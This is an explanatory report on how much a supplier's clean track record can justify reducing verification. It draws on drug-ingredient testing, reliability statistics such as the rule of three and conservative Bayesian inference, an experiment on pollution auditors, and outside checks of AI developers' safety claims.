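# When a supplier's good track record justifies checking its safety claims less

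## Suppliers, safety claims and the cost of checking

Buyers and regulators rarely test every claim a seller makes about a product, and many test less as the seller's claims keep proving true. Manufacturers have long done this with raw materials and machine parts. Anyone who relies on what artificial intelligence (AI) companies publish about the safety of their systems now faces the same choice. Checking less saves money and time, sometimes without reducing safety, but at other times it lets a fall in quality go unnoticed until someone gets hurt.

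A company that makes cough syrup buys glycerin, a thick, sweet liquid. Each shipment comes with a certificate of analysis, which lists the seller's tests of the batch and their results. The company can repeat those tests in its own laboratory or rely on the certificate. If it has repeated them on fifty shipments and the certificate was right every time, should it test the fifty-first?

According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements*, a drug maker may accept a supplier's test results in place of its own if it still tests the ingredient's identity and periodically confirms that the supplier's results are reliable. FDA's *Dynamic Blending Specialists, Inc* (2025) is a warning letter to a Utah maker of toothpaste and pain-relief gel that had relied on its suppliers' certificates without confirming their reliability,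 and had not properly tested its glycerin. The firm offered to sample the first lot from each supplier and later lots periodically. FDA did not object to periodic checking itself, but it rejected the offer because it included no test methods or timetable and because the firm had not considered reviewing products it had already sold.

In this report, a supplier is whoever delivers a product together with claims about its safety, and a claim is any statement about the product or the supplier that could prove false. Verification is checking by someone other than the supplier, so the glycerin seller's own laboratory work does not count, however careful it is. A lot is a batch that the buyer accepts or refuses as a whole. A track record consists of the outcomes of past checks and uses of a supplier's products, including how many claims anyone checked. Certificates that nobody tested do not count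 as successes. Drift is a fall in quality or truthfulness after the buyer has reduced its checking. It can be deliberate, as when a seller moves to a cheaper source because nobody is checking, or unintended, as when a good technician retires.

### Three ways to check less

A buyer can check fewer items. Process Development Forum's *CoAs Help Secure the Supply Chain* describes the usual practice for drug ingredients. The buyer confirms a new supplier's certificate of analysis on every shipment, then only periodically once the supplier has a history of accurate results, but keeps doing the identity test. Some goods can only be checked by sample because testing uses them up. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of wartime bullets. Test-firing all of them would leave none to ship, but without any testing the army may not discover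 the bad ones until battle.

A buyer can also keep checking every item but use a weaker check. This lowers detection power, the probability that a check finds a fault that is there, and it can fall to zero without anyone noticing. For example, sellers have passed on glycerin that contained diethylene glycol, an industrial liquid that can fatally poison people. The official US identity test for glycerin has three parts. One measures how the sample absorbs infrared light, and another uses gas chromatography, which separates a mixture into its components. FDA's *Testing of Glycerin, Propylene Glycol, Maltitol Solution, Hydrogenated Starch Hydrolysate, Sorbitol Solution* (2023) explains that the infrared part identifies glycerin but cannot detect diethylene glycol, while gas chromatography can measure it down to the safety limit of 0.10%. A company that ran only the infrared test on every lot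 for ten years would therefore have a long record of passed tests but no evidence from them about whether any lot contained diethylene glycol.

Finally, a buyer can stop testing and accept the supplier's own evidence. How much assurance the buyer loses depends on that evidence. A certificate is a summary, and a test report with the measurements should support it. The trade publication PharmTech describes Kim Chemicals, a maker of chest rubs, where FDA investigators found no records to support the results on the certificates. Technicians wrote their results on a piece of paper, copied them onto the certificate and destroyed the paper, so nobody could check afterwards whether the two matched. In *Importing Liquid Cough and Cold Medicine from India*, the FDA lists reliance on a supplier's certificate under "flawed evidence of testing" and asks importers for the chemical test report.

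Most real arrangements combine these approaches. The cough-syrup company might accept certificates for purity, run the identity test on every lot, and repeat the full set of tests on every tenth lot. Much depends on the quality of the remaining checks, meaning whatever verification continues after a reduction.

### Two errors with unequal costs

The company can be wrong in two directions. It can keep testing a sound supplier and pay to learn what it already knew, or it can trust an unsound one. (Statisticians have a related pair for single lots. SEBoK's *Acceptance Sampling (glossary)*, an entry in a systems-engineering reference work, uses "producer risk" for the case where a good lot fails its test and "consumer risk" for the case where a bad lot passes.)

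Needless checking costs money, and with an excellent supplier it adds little assurance. Michel Baudin, in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), works through an example from car parts. A buyer has received a million units in daily lots of 1,000 and found three defective. If it accepts the next lot without inspection, the chance that the lot contains no defective units is about 99.6%. Inspecting 260 of the 1,000 units raises that to 99.7%, and inspecting 510 raises it to 99.8%, so the buyer would have to inspect about half of every daily lot to gain 0.2 percentage points. Baudin concludes that inexpensive gauges built into the buyer's own production line do more good, which seems right for car parts. However, his figures assume that the supplier's quality stays the same, so they don't account for drift.

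The opposite error, checking too little, has killed hundreds of people. At least 80 people died in Haiti in 1995 and 1996 from syrup made with contaminated glycerin, and contaminated children's medicines killed more than 300 people across at least seven countries in 2022 and 2023, most of them under five years old. FDA found that in both the earlier outbreaks and the recent one, the syrup makers had relied on the certificate that came with the ingredient. Koul (2026), in *CDSCO asks states, UTs to mandate raw material tests for drugmakers*, reports that India's drug regulator told state authorities in October 2026 to enforce testing of every batch of raw material. At least 22 children had died from toxic syrup in one district, and inspectors had then found that several licensed manufacturers did not test each batch.

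These cases don't quite show a good track record misleading buyers, since nothing in the agency's account suggests that the syrup makers had carefully tested their sellers for years and then relaxed. Often they could not have said whose record they were relying on, because the certificate was a copy on a distributor's letterhead and the glycerin might have changed hands several times since manufacture. As FDA points out, a supplier's history reflects mistakes under that supplier's control, not necessarily what happens to the goods afterwards. But the cases do show the asymmetry between testing too much and trusting too much. A company can see the laboratory bill for excessive testing and stop whenever it likes, but it may see no sign of excessive trust until patients die, when it is too late to correct the mistake.

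### When a check pays

Put these pieces together and there is a simple comparison. A check pays when

*probability of a fault × detection power × harm avoided > cost of the check.*

The left side of the inequality is the harm that the check is expected to prevent. In 1986, the American statistician W. E. Deming gave a version for a perfect test, one with a detection power of 1, which Baudin calls the "tipping point". Under this rule, a buyer inspects every piece if the fraction of defectives is greater than the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and inspects none if it is smaller.

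Here it is for a lot of glycerin, with invented figures:

| Situation | Probability of a fault | Detection power | Harm avoided | Expected benefit | Cost of check | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seller | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | $10 million | $9,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Seller with a good record | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | $10 million | $900 | $2,000 | No |
| Good record, more severe harm | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | $200 million | $18,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
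| New seller, test blind to the fault | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | $10 million | $0 | $100 | No |

Only the probability of a fault differs between the top two rows, and that is all a good record can change. It does not make the test more accurate or cheaper, or the poison less harmful. So the record that justifies skipping the test when a fault would cost $10 million does not justify it when a fault would cost $200 million. Testing costs more than it saves on average once the probability of a fault drops below 1 in 4,500 lots in the milder case, or 1 in 90,000 in the severe one. A company that receives one lot a day would need almost 250 years to receive 90,000.

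The comparison is crude, and most of what it leaves out favours checking. The harm is hard to value in money. Baudin, who is writing about car parts rather than harm to children, thinks damage to the buyer's reputation is the largest part of it and admits that nobody can easily put a number on that. The syrup maker pays for the test while the patient bears most of the risk, so a company that counts only its own losses will stop testing sooner than a regulator would want. The inequality also treats each lot separately, although the buyer also learns something about tomorrow's lot by testing today's. Finally, it assumes that testing doesn't affect the probability of a fault, when the supplier may be careful because it expects a test.

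### AI developers as suppliers

An AI developer fits the definition of a supplier fairly closely. It delivers a model, the trained system that customers use, and publishes statements about what the model can do and what keeps it from doing harm. Customers rely on those statements when they build the model into their own products, and regulators rely on them when deciding whether to intervene. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which argues for outside audits of the leading developers, adds investors and insurers to the list. The public also relies on the statements, without having bought or agreed to anything.

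Developers make at least four kinds of claim, and each calls for a different check.

Test results are the closest match to the glycerin certificate. If a developer reports that its model scored below the level at which it would seriously help someone build a biological weapon, an outsider can rerun the test. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that reruns often reveal errors in the original testing or show that the results are surprisingly sensitive to small changes in wording. Reruns also take a lot of time and computing power, and they may require a near-identical copy of the model along with the exact prompts and scoring rules.

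Claims about safeguards are about measures meant to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders check these claims by trying to get past the safeguards. If they succeed, the claim is false, but if they fail, they may just have lacked skill or time.

An auditor needs records and interviews to check a company's internal procedures, because testing the product cannot reveal them. These procedures include how the company guards the model against theft, who decides on a release, and how staff use unreleased models.

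Unlike other safety claims, a promise about future conduct can't be tested when it is made. Developers' safety frameworks, for example, typically commit them to add protections if a model crosses some threshold of dangerous ability. A developer builds a record of keeping such promises only when the condition arises and keeping the promise requires the developer to give something up. A good record on one kind of claim may therefore be weak evidence about another. A developer whose test scores hold up every time someone reruns the tests has shown that it reports scores honestly, but it has shown little about what it will do when a competitor is about to overtake it.

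All three ways of checking less already have counterparts here. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors more commonly rerun selected results than whole sets of tests, picking those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They can also review a test's design without running it, but this check is shallower and cannot catch mistakes in how the test was carried out. Or they can work from what the company gives them, as they largely do at the lower levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe. Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders can rarely tell from published information the precise conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

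The comparison with glycerin has one weakness. Every lot of glycerin is supposed to be the same substance, and the pharmacopoeia prescribes how to test it, but AI developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and have no agreed technical standards for testing dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Even Baudin, who is willing to accept a proven supplier's shipments without inspection, limits this to mature processes. He says not to expect such quality from new products or from high-technology industries, where a product is obsolete by the time its process has matured.

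Whether a buyer, regulator or auditor can safely check a supplier less depends on what the supplier's record shows about the probability of a fault, given how many claims were checked and how well. It also depends on whether that record still applies to the current product, what the supplier would gain by lowering its standards once checks are reduced, and how soon the remaining checks would reveal that it had. A company that fully tests every tenth daily shipment could use nine bad ones before a test finds the problem, and whether that is tolerable depends on how dangerous the fault is.

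## What a clean record can prove

Fifty accurate certificates in a row make it implausible that a glycerin seller has a high rate of bad lots, and the cough-syrup company can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be. They do not show that the seller never ships a bad lot, because a seller with one bad lot in a hundred would produce the same record more often than not.

### The limit after n clean checks

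Suppose that a fraction *p* of the seller's lots is faulty, that the company's test catches every faulty lot, and that the result for one lot has no bearing on the next. Each check then comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks in a row come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a fault rate of 10%, fifty clean checks in a row would happen about once in 200 attempts, so a company that has just seen fifty can reasonably dismiss that rate. At 1% they would happen about 60% of the time, so it can't dismiss 1%. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit:

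*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n*

(The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.) For fifty shipments the limit is 5.8%, or one bad lot in 17.

Doctors know the short version as the rule of three, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. They wanted surgeons to remember it when a journal reports a complication rate of zero, or when they have not yet had a disaster with an operation themselves.

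| Clean checks | Upper limit if the check finds every fault | Upper limit if it finds half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 28% |
| 60 | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 13,500 | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 2,250 |
| 270,000 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 45,000 |

In the earlier glycerin example, testing began to cost more than it saved once the fault rate fell to 1 in 4,500 lots if a bad lot would do $10 million of harm, or 1 in 90,000 if it would do $200 million. A company that receives one lot a day would need 37 years of clean tests to bring the upper limit on the fault rate down to 1 in 4,500, and about 740 years to bring it down to 1 in 90,000. No buyer will wait that long, so one who stops testing for a rare and deadly fault "because of the record" is also relying on something else, such as knowledge of how the seller makes the product or a second safeguard further along. That may be reasonable, but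 the buyer should then examine whatever else it is relying on too.

The 95% confidence limit on the fault rate means only that any higher rate would have produced so clean a record at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the fault rate has a 95% chance of lying below the limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a study of how to judge self-driving cars from road tests, explains the difference. To put a probability on the fault rate itself, an assessor needs a belief about it from before the tests, which statisticians call a prior.

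A buyer also can't simply add suppliers' limits together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that doing so compounds the pessimism in each limit. If a machine has ten parts from ten suppliers, each with 300 clean checks, adding the ten limits of 1% suggests that as many as one machine in ten could contain a faulty part. But if 1% of each supplier's parts were faulty, it would be next to impossible for the suppliers to pass all 3,000 checks. Pooling the checks gives a limit of about 1% for the whole machine.

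### When a check counts for less than one

The calculation so far assumes that the test catches every fault. If it misses half of them, 20 clean checks limit the rate of faults that the test would catch to 14%, and the true rate to 28%. The buyer divides the limit by the test's detection power, which is the share of faults it catches. If the power is zero, no number of passes sets a limit, as with the infrared test for glycerin and diethylene glycol, or the contaminant in Chinese milk that routine tests did not look for. Because a test's power differs from one kind of fault to another, a seller's record may be strong evidence of purity but no evidence that the product is free of poison. To estimate the power, a buyer can slip known bad samples into the laboratory's work, or repeat some of the checks with a better method.

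Checks also provide less evidence when they resemble each other. Suppose the seller fills twenty drums from four tank loads, and contamination would affect a whole tank. Testing all twenty drums then amounts to four checks, and the upper limit is 53% instead of 14%. Software testers have the same problem when their test cases are variations of a few basic cases.

Even a suspicion that tests are not independent can weaken the evidence from a clean record. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of an assessor who is 75% sure, before testing, that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The assessor wants to become confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, every clean test raises this confidence towards 100%. If the assessor has some doubt about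 independence, confidence can rise to a peak and then fall as the clean run gets longer.

A very long clean run has more than one possible explanation. The system may be excellent, or the results may all be clean for a shared reason unrelated to its safety, such as tests that are too easy or scorers who miss failures. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail eventually, so past some point, a longer clean run makes the second explanation more likely.

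If the assessor thinks the system might contain no faults, however, more clean tests never lower confidence, but confidence levels off below certainty. Salako and Zhao use 70% initial confidence in a fault-free system for a simple nuclear protection system. If the assessor also has a 10% suspicion (an invented figure) that failures cluster, their formula gives a ceiling of about 87.5%, however many clean tests follow.

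For software that nobody expects to be fault-free, such as a self-driving car's, a record with a few failures can be better evidence than a record with none. A long run without any failure eventually lowers confidence, as in the first example. After a few failures, however, enough further successes can bring confidence close to 100%, because a failure followed by successes shows that each result doesn't simply repeat the one before.

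These are worst cases. Salako and Zhao look for the lowest confidence that the assessor's stated beliefs allow, and a real assessor might well be more confident. Still, these cases are a good reason to use the next thousand tests on something of a different kind.

Checks also become less informative with age, because suppliers change. Suppose a sound supplier has a 5% chance each month of slipping, perhaps because it changes owners or finds a cheaper source. If nobody checks it for 12 months, the chance that it is still sound is 0.95^12, or about 54%, however long its record was before the gap. A few clean checks after the gap add little confidence. If a supplier that has slipped ships one bad lot in ten, one clean check raises the probability that the supplier is sound from 54% to 57%, and it takes about twenty to reach 91%.

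The 5% is invented and probably high for a settled manufacturer. At 1% a month, the supplier is still sound after a year with probability 0.89. But the buyer needs some such figure, and the best source is how often comparable suppliers have slipped. (A new version of the product raises a related question, which the next section takes up.)

Finally, a clean record proves less if the supplier chose which claims to check. Suppose a supplier makes 100 claims, and a buyer picks 20 at random, checks them properly and finds them all true. The buyer can then say with 95% confidence that at most 12 of the 100 are false, because with 13 or more false claims, a random sample of 20 would be clean less than 5% of the time. If the supplier had picked the 20, the other 80 could all be false and the record would look the same.

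A buyer that singles out suppliers with perfect records can mistake luck for quality. Suppose 5% of every supplier's lots are faulty, and the buyer checks 20 lots from each of 100 suppliers. About 36 suppliers will have perfect records by luck. If the buyer rewards them with lighter checks, it will be checking those 36 less even though they are no better than the rest.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

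The rule of three uses only the count of clean checks, though a buyer usually knows more than that about a supplier. Ordinary Bayesian statistics can use this knowledge, but it requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible fault rate, and few people can honestly supply one. Zhao and colleagues point out that analysts tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve, which adds assumptions that nobody has argued for, and that these assumptions can largely determine the answer when the data contain no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference, which reliability researchers introduced in 2011, requires only the beliefs that the assessor can defend. The assessor finds the worst prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the confidence it gives.

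Zhao and colleagues ask how many miles without a fatality would make an assessor 95% confident that a company's self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and the company aims to build cars that are 100 times safer. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the company has reached this goal. That confidence might come from a simple safety system that stops the car when the driving software goes wrong and that engineers can verify separately. The assessor has no view on how the other 10% is spread over levels of safety worse than the goal.

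The worst prior puts all of its weight on two fatality rates. The 90% sits exactly at the company's goal, which is the worst rate that this belief permits. The 10% sits barely above the human rate. Cars there would fail the requirement, but by so little that road testing has the hardest time exposing them. With *g* for the goal, *h* for the human rate and *n* for the miles driven, Bayes' rule gives:

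*confidence = 0.9(1 − g)^n ÷ [0.9(1 − g)^n + 0.1(1 − h)^n]*

After 69 million miles, cars at the goal would have a clean record with probability 0.99, and cars that only just fail would have one with probability 0.47. So the confidence is 0.893 ÷ (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%.

The classical method requires 275 million miles for the same claim. A flat prior, which treats every fatality rate from 0 to 100% per mile as equally likely, requires almost exactly the same number. This prior implies an even chance that the car kills someone in more than half of the miles it drives. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence that the company has reached its goal, the conservative method requires 476 million miles. With higher initial confidence, it can require much less testing than the classical method, provided that someone has good grounds for that confidence.

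The conclusion depends mostly on that proviso. The assessor was 90% confident before the first mile, and 69 million miles added only five percentage points, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has most reason to question the 90%. Zhao and colleagues would estimate that figure from the fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that proved sound after long use, with some caution about the data. No number of clean miles can support a claim that the cars are better than the goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it.

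The same arithmetic works for glycerin. Suppose an inspection of the seller's factory leaves the syrup company 90% confident that at most one lot in 100,000 is bad. The company then needs about 3,500 clean tests, instead of 13,500, to be 95% confident that the rate of bad lots is below 1 in 4,500. Testing one lot a day would still take almost ten years, but the reduction makes the inspection worthwhile if it can really justify 90% confidence.

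The worst prior depends on the question. The worst prior for judging whether the fatality rate is below the human one is not the worst for estimating the expected fatality rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that an analyst who reuses it for the second question will be too optimistic. Some statisticians also object to any deliberate pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and form a full prior from everything one knows.

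The objection has force, as the earlier cost comparison shows when applied to 9,000 clean glycerin lots. If the company takes the upper limit, 1 in 3,000, as the probability of a fault, a $2,000 test prevents $3,000 of expected harm, so the company keeps testing. If it uses the average rate under a flat prior, about 1 in 9,000, the test prevents $1,000, so the company stops. The average is the right number for a company weighing its own money, and the upper limit would make it test too long. But a regulator has to justify its decision to people who don't share its prior, some of whom will drink the syrup, so a figure that holds for every prior consistent with the stated beliefs is more useful to it than an honest guess.

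### After a failure

Records rarely stay clean. Suppose a safety system fails during testing and the supplier finds and fixes the fault. It is more conservative to keep the failure in the record, along with the successes, and assume the fix changed nothing than to discard the earlier results and make the supplier start again from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, follow earlier work by Littlewood and Wright in arguing that starting from zero is too lenient, though it seems strict.

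Their example gives the number of test demands a system must face before an assessor can put a 99% probability on it handling the next 46 correctly. The totals below include the demands the system failed.

| Failures so far | Total demands needed, flat prior | Total demands needed, conservative prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

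If the failure comes at demand 1,000, then under the flat prior a supplier that starts again needs 4,602 further clean demands, while one that keeps the failure on its record needs 8,229. The supplier gains more from starting again when the failure comes earlier.

The conservative column uses the same probabilities as the flat prior for the failure rate falling in each of three broad ranges, but is calculated from the worst case within those ranges. This requires ten times as much testing when there are no failures, and between five and six times as much after a failure. With some other choices of range, no amount of later success is enough after a single failure. Salako and Muhammad don't regard this as a defect of the method, since the assessor learns from it that the stated beliefs were too weak to support the claim.

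Assuming that a fix changes nothing removes a supplier's incentive to declare every failure solved and restart the count. This is not quite the worst case, because a repair can introduce a new fault.

What a record can prove also depends on how detailed it is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. Whether the log distinguishes these two kinds of failure matters only once the monitor has failed. After one failure, an assessor who knows only that a failure occurred can return to 95% confidence after enough further successes, but an assessor with the same prior beliefs who also knows which kind it was may never do so. This is because those beliefs leave open the possibility that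 a good monitor almost never fails in that particular way, so even one such failure counts heavily against the monitor.

The assessor with the less detailed log therefore reaches the more optimistic conclusion, even though both assessors are trying to be conservative. The better-informed assessor's confidence can also recover if there is a justified minimum rate for each kind of failure. A buyer who receives only a count of incidents from a supplier should ask what the incidents were before deciding how much confidence to restore.

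### Who produced the record

All these calculations assume that the recorded results are accurate, but the person who records them often works for the supplier. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this matters in a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificate if they filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper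 audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping some readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the re-measurements. Near the end, they had the same colleges re-measure a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

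Under the old system, audit readings were often false. For particulates (fine solid matter in the smoke), auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, but 59% were over it when re-measured. Auditors placed 73% of plants in the narrow band just below the limit, where a reading looks compliant without looking suspicious, but the re-measurements placed only 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

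These auditors reported at most about one particulate violation in eight. At that rate, twenty clean audits would not rule out, at the 95% level, a plant that exceeded the limit every day. Even this calculation is generous because it assumes that the auditor misses violations by chance, whereas an auditor who depends on the plant for next year's fee may miss all of them. A regulator who treated the audits as a track record would have seen 93% compliance on particulates and might have decided to inspect less.

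The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly where the plant was not paying them. An auditor's good record under one arrangement is therefore poor evidence about its reports under another. The firms' overlap also makes it hard to attribute the result to the new system attracting better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors putting 39% of plants in the band just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the re-measurements.

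About 30% of the plants under each system filed no audit in a given year. The worst polluters might have been among them, so Duflo and colleagues' final survey of emissions covered plants whether or not they had filed. In that survey, plants under the new system had cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

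The experiment can't show which part of the new system caused the improvement, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central pay and re-measurement together. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Under the old system, auditors whose readings had recently been re-measured reported more accurately afterwards, perhaps because they thought it could happen again. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If plants still choose their auditors, for example, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency even when someone else sets the fee.

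## Whether the record carries over to a changed product

Fifty accurate certificates describe glycerin that one factory made by one process for one use. If the seller moves production to a new plant, or the syrup company starts putting the glycerin into an injection with tighter purity limits, the old record is still true but may no longer be relevant. Zhao and colleagues assume that a self-driving car gets a new failure rate when engineers thoroughly retrain one of its components or when it moves to another country. The old rate is then useful only to the extent that the assessor has reason to think the two rates are related.

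### The "no worse" argument

Engineers usually relate the two rates by arguing that the new system is no worse than the existing one. Many industries use some form of this argument. The FDA offers simplified approval for a new medical device if the maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French law requires that a railway remain "globally at least equivalent" in safety after any change. Safety standards for industrial electronics and for cars allow "proven in use" arguments, in which a long safe history supports a component's further use.

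None of these rules settles how much the old evidence should count once new evidence comes in. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), assessors often either reuse all the old evidence or discard it all. Reusing all of it assumes that the change made no difference. Discarding it makes the supplier start from zero after even the smallest improvement, which gives the supplier a reason to delay improvements or keep quiet about them.

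The argument can fail even when the product hasn't changed. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused the inertial platform of Ariane 4, the unit that tracks the rocket's motion. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) recall in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that the belief that the new rocket would be no harder on the unit than the old one proved wrong.

### From winter driving to summer driving

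Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao propose a middle course. They imagine a self-driving car that has driven through autumn and winter in one city without a failure and will now drive there in spring and summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but rain, darkness and glare become less frequent. The car has an unknown probability of failing in a randomly chosen traffic scenario, *X_A* in winter and *X_B* in summer. Before looking at the driving record, the assessor states three beliefs:

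*Pr(X_A ≤ ε) = θ, Pr(X_B ≤ ε) = θ, Pr(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ*

The first two beliefs put a limit on each failure probability. In the example, the assessor is 80% confident (θ = 0.8) that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 (ε) in winter, and equally confident about summer. The assessor is 90% confident (φ = 0.9) in the third, the "no worse" belief, because adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving. The paper gives no formula for getting 90% from those two percentages.

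The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. As in other conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor takes the worst prior that fits these beliefs and updates it on the clean driving record. After *n_A* clean winter scenarios and *n_B* clean summer ones, the update multiplies the weight of each pair of failure probabilities (*X_A*, *X_B*) by (1 − *X_A*)^*n_A* × (1 − *X_B*)^*n_B*, so pairs that make a clean record more likely keep more of their weight.

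Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 200 clean summer scenarios give a confidence of 84.4% with no winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. In their example, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving soon stops raising confidence. The following prior fits all three beliefs and shows why.

| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Effect of 1,000 clean winter scenarios |
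|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Slightly less likely |
| 10% | Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 10% | Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | Ruled out |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Much less likely |

The second row describes a car that never fails in winter but is unsafe in summer. However long the car goes without failing in winter, this possibility becomes less likely only with failure-free summer driving or a better argument that summer is no worse.

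The paper omits its proof, and its percentages look too high. The worst case can't be higher than the result from any permitted prior, and the table's prior, which is permitted, gives 82.7% without the winter record and 84.7% with it. By this calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones, and no winter record, however long, is worth more than about 260. Although these figures differ from the paper's, the conclusion about old evidence still holds.

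In the same calculation, the worst-case confidence depends heavily on φ. After 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones, it is 91% if φ is 0.99, 85% if φ is 0.9, and 76% if φ is 0.8. At 0.8, the assessor is less confident than with no winter record. This counterintuitive result occurs because a clean winter rules out cars that are bad in winter and good in summer, and those cars had counted in favour of a safe summer.

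### When the product itself changes

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues vary only the driving conditions and leave changes to the car's software for later work. Littlewood and colleagues had already studied cases where the system itself is replaced. In one of their examples, an operator replaces a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system with a new one that meets the same requirements and that its engineers believe is better.

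Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The probability that both beliefs are true, and therefore that the new system also fails on at most one demand in 1,000, is at least 89%. In the worst case, there is an 11% probability that the new system fails on every demand. Before any tests, the assessor therefore has to allow for an average failure probability of about 0.11, despite the old system's good record.

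| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case expected probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 |

The first ten tests help most because a system that fails most of the time would almost certainly fail one of them. However many tests the new system passes, the figure never falls below 0.001. The assessor has only said that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and that the new one is probably no worse, and both statements would be true if each system failed exactly once in 1,000 demands. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs grounds for thinking that the old system may fail much less often than that. If the assessor is also 50% sure that the old system has no faults, 10,000 tests without a failure bring the figure down to 0.000037.

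Using the old system's estimated range of failure rates as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of the paper's examples, the old system has an expected failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 clean tests of the new system, this prior gives an expected failure probability of about 1 in 112,000, but the worst case is 1 in 38,000. The old system may have been terrible, in which case the new one could be better but still mediocre, and clean tests take much longer to rule out a mediocre system than a terrible one.

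Relying on the old system can increase the amount of testing needed. In Littlewood and colleagues' analysis, an assessor who is only 90% sure that the replacement is no worse needs 100,000 failure-free tests to support a failure probability of about 1 in 8,800. The classical method, which ignores the old system, needs about 40,000 for 99% confidence in the same figure. If the assessor is certain that the replacement is no worse, relying on the old system saves tests, because 100,000 are enough to support a figure of 1 in 38,000, for which the classical method needs 175,000.

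Littlewood and colleagues suggest several sources of confidence that a changed product is no worse than the old one. A programmer who fixes a bug is more likely to improve the software than to make it worse, so 50% confidence would be cautious. Adding a monitor that catches some of the old system's failures justifies more confidence, though the monitor might have a design fault of its own. Swapping in a more reliable component is less safe than it sounds, because the component may meet its specification perfectly when the specification is wrong for the system. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on the "no worse" belief in practice.

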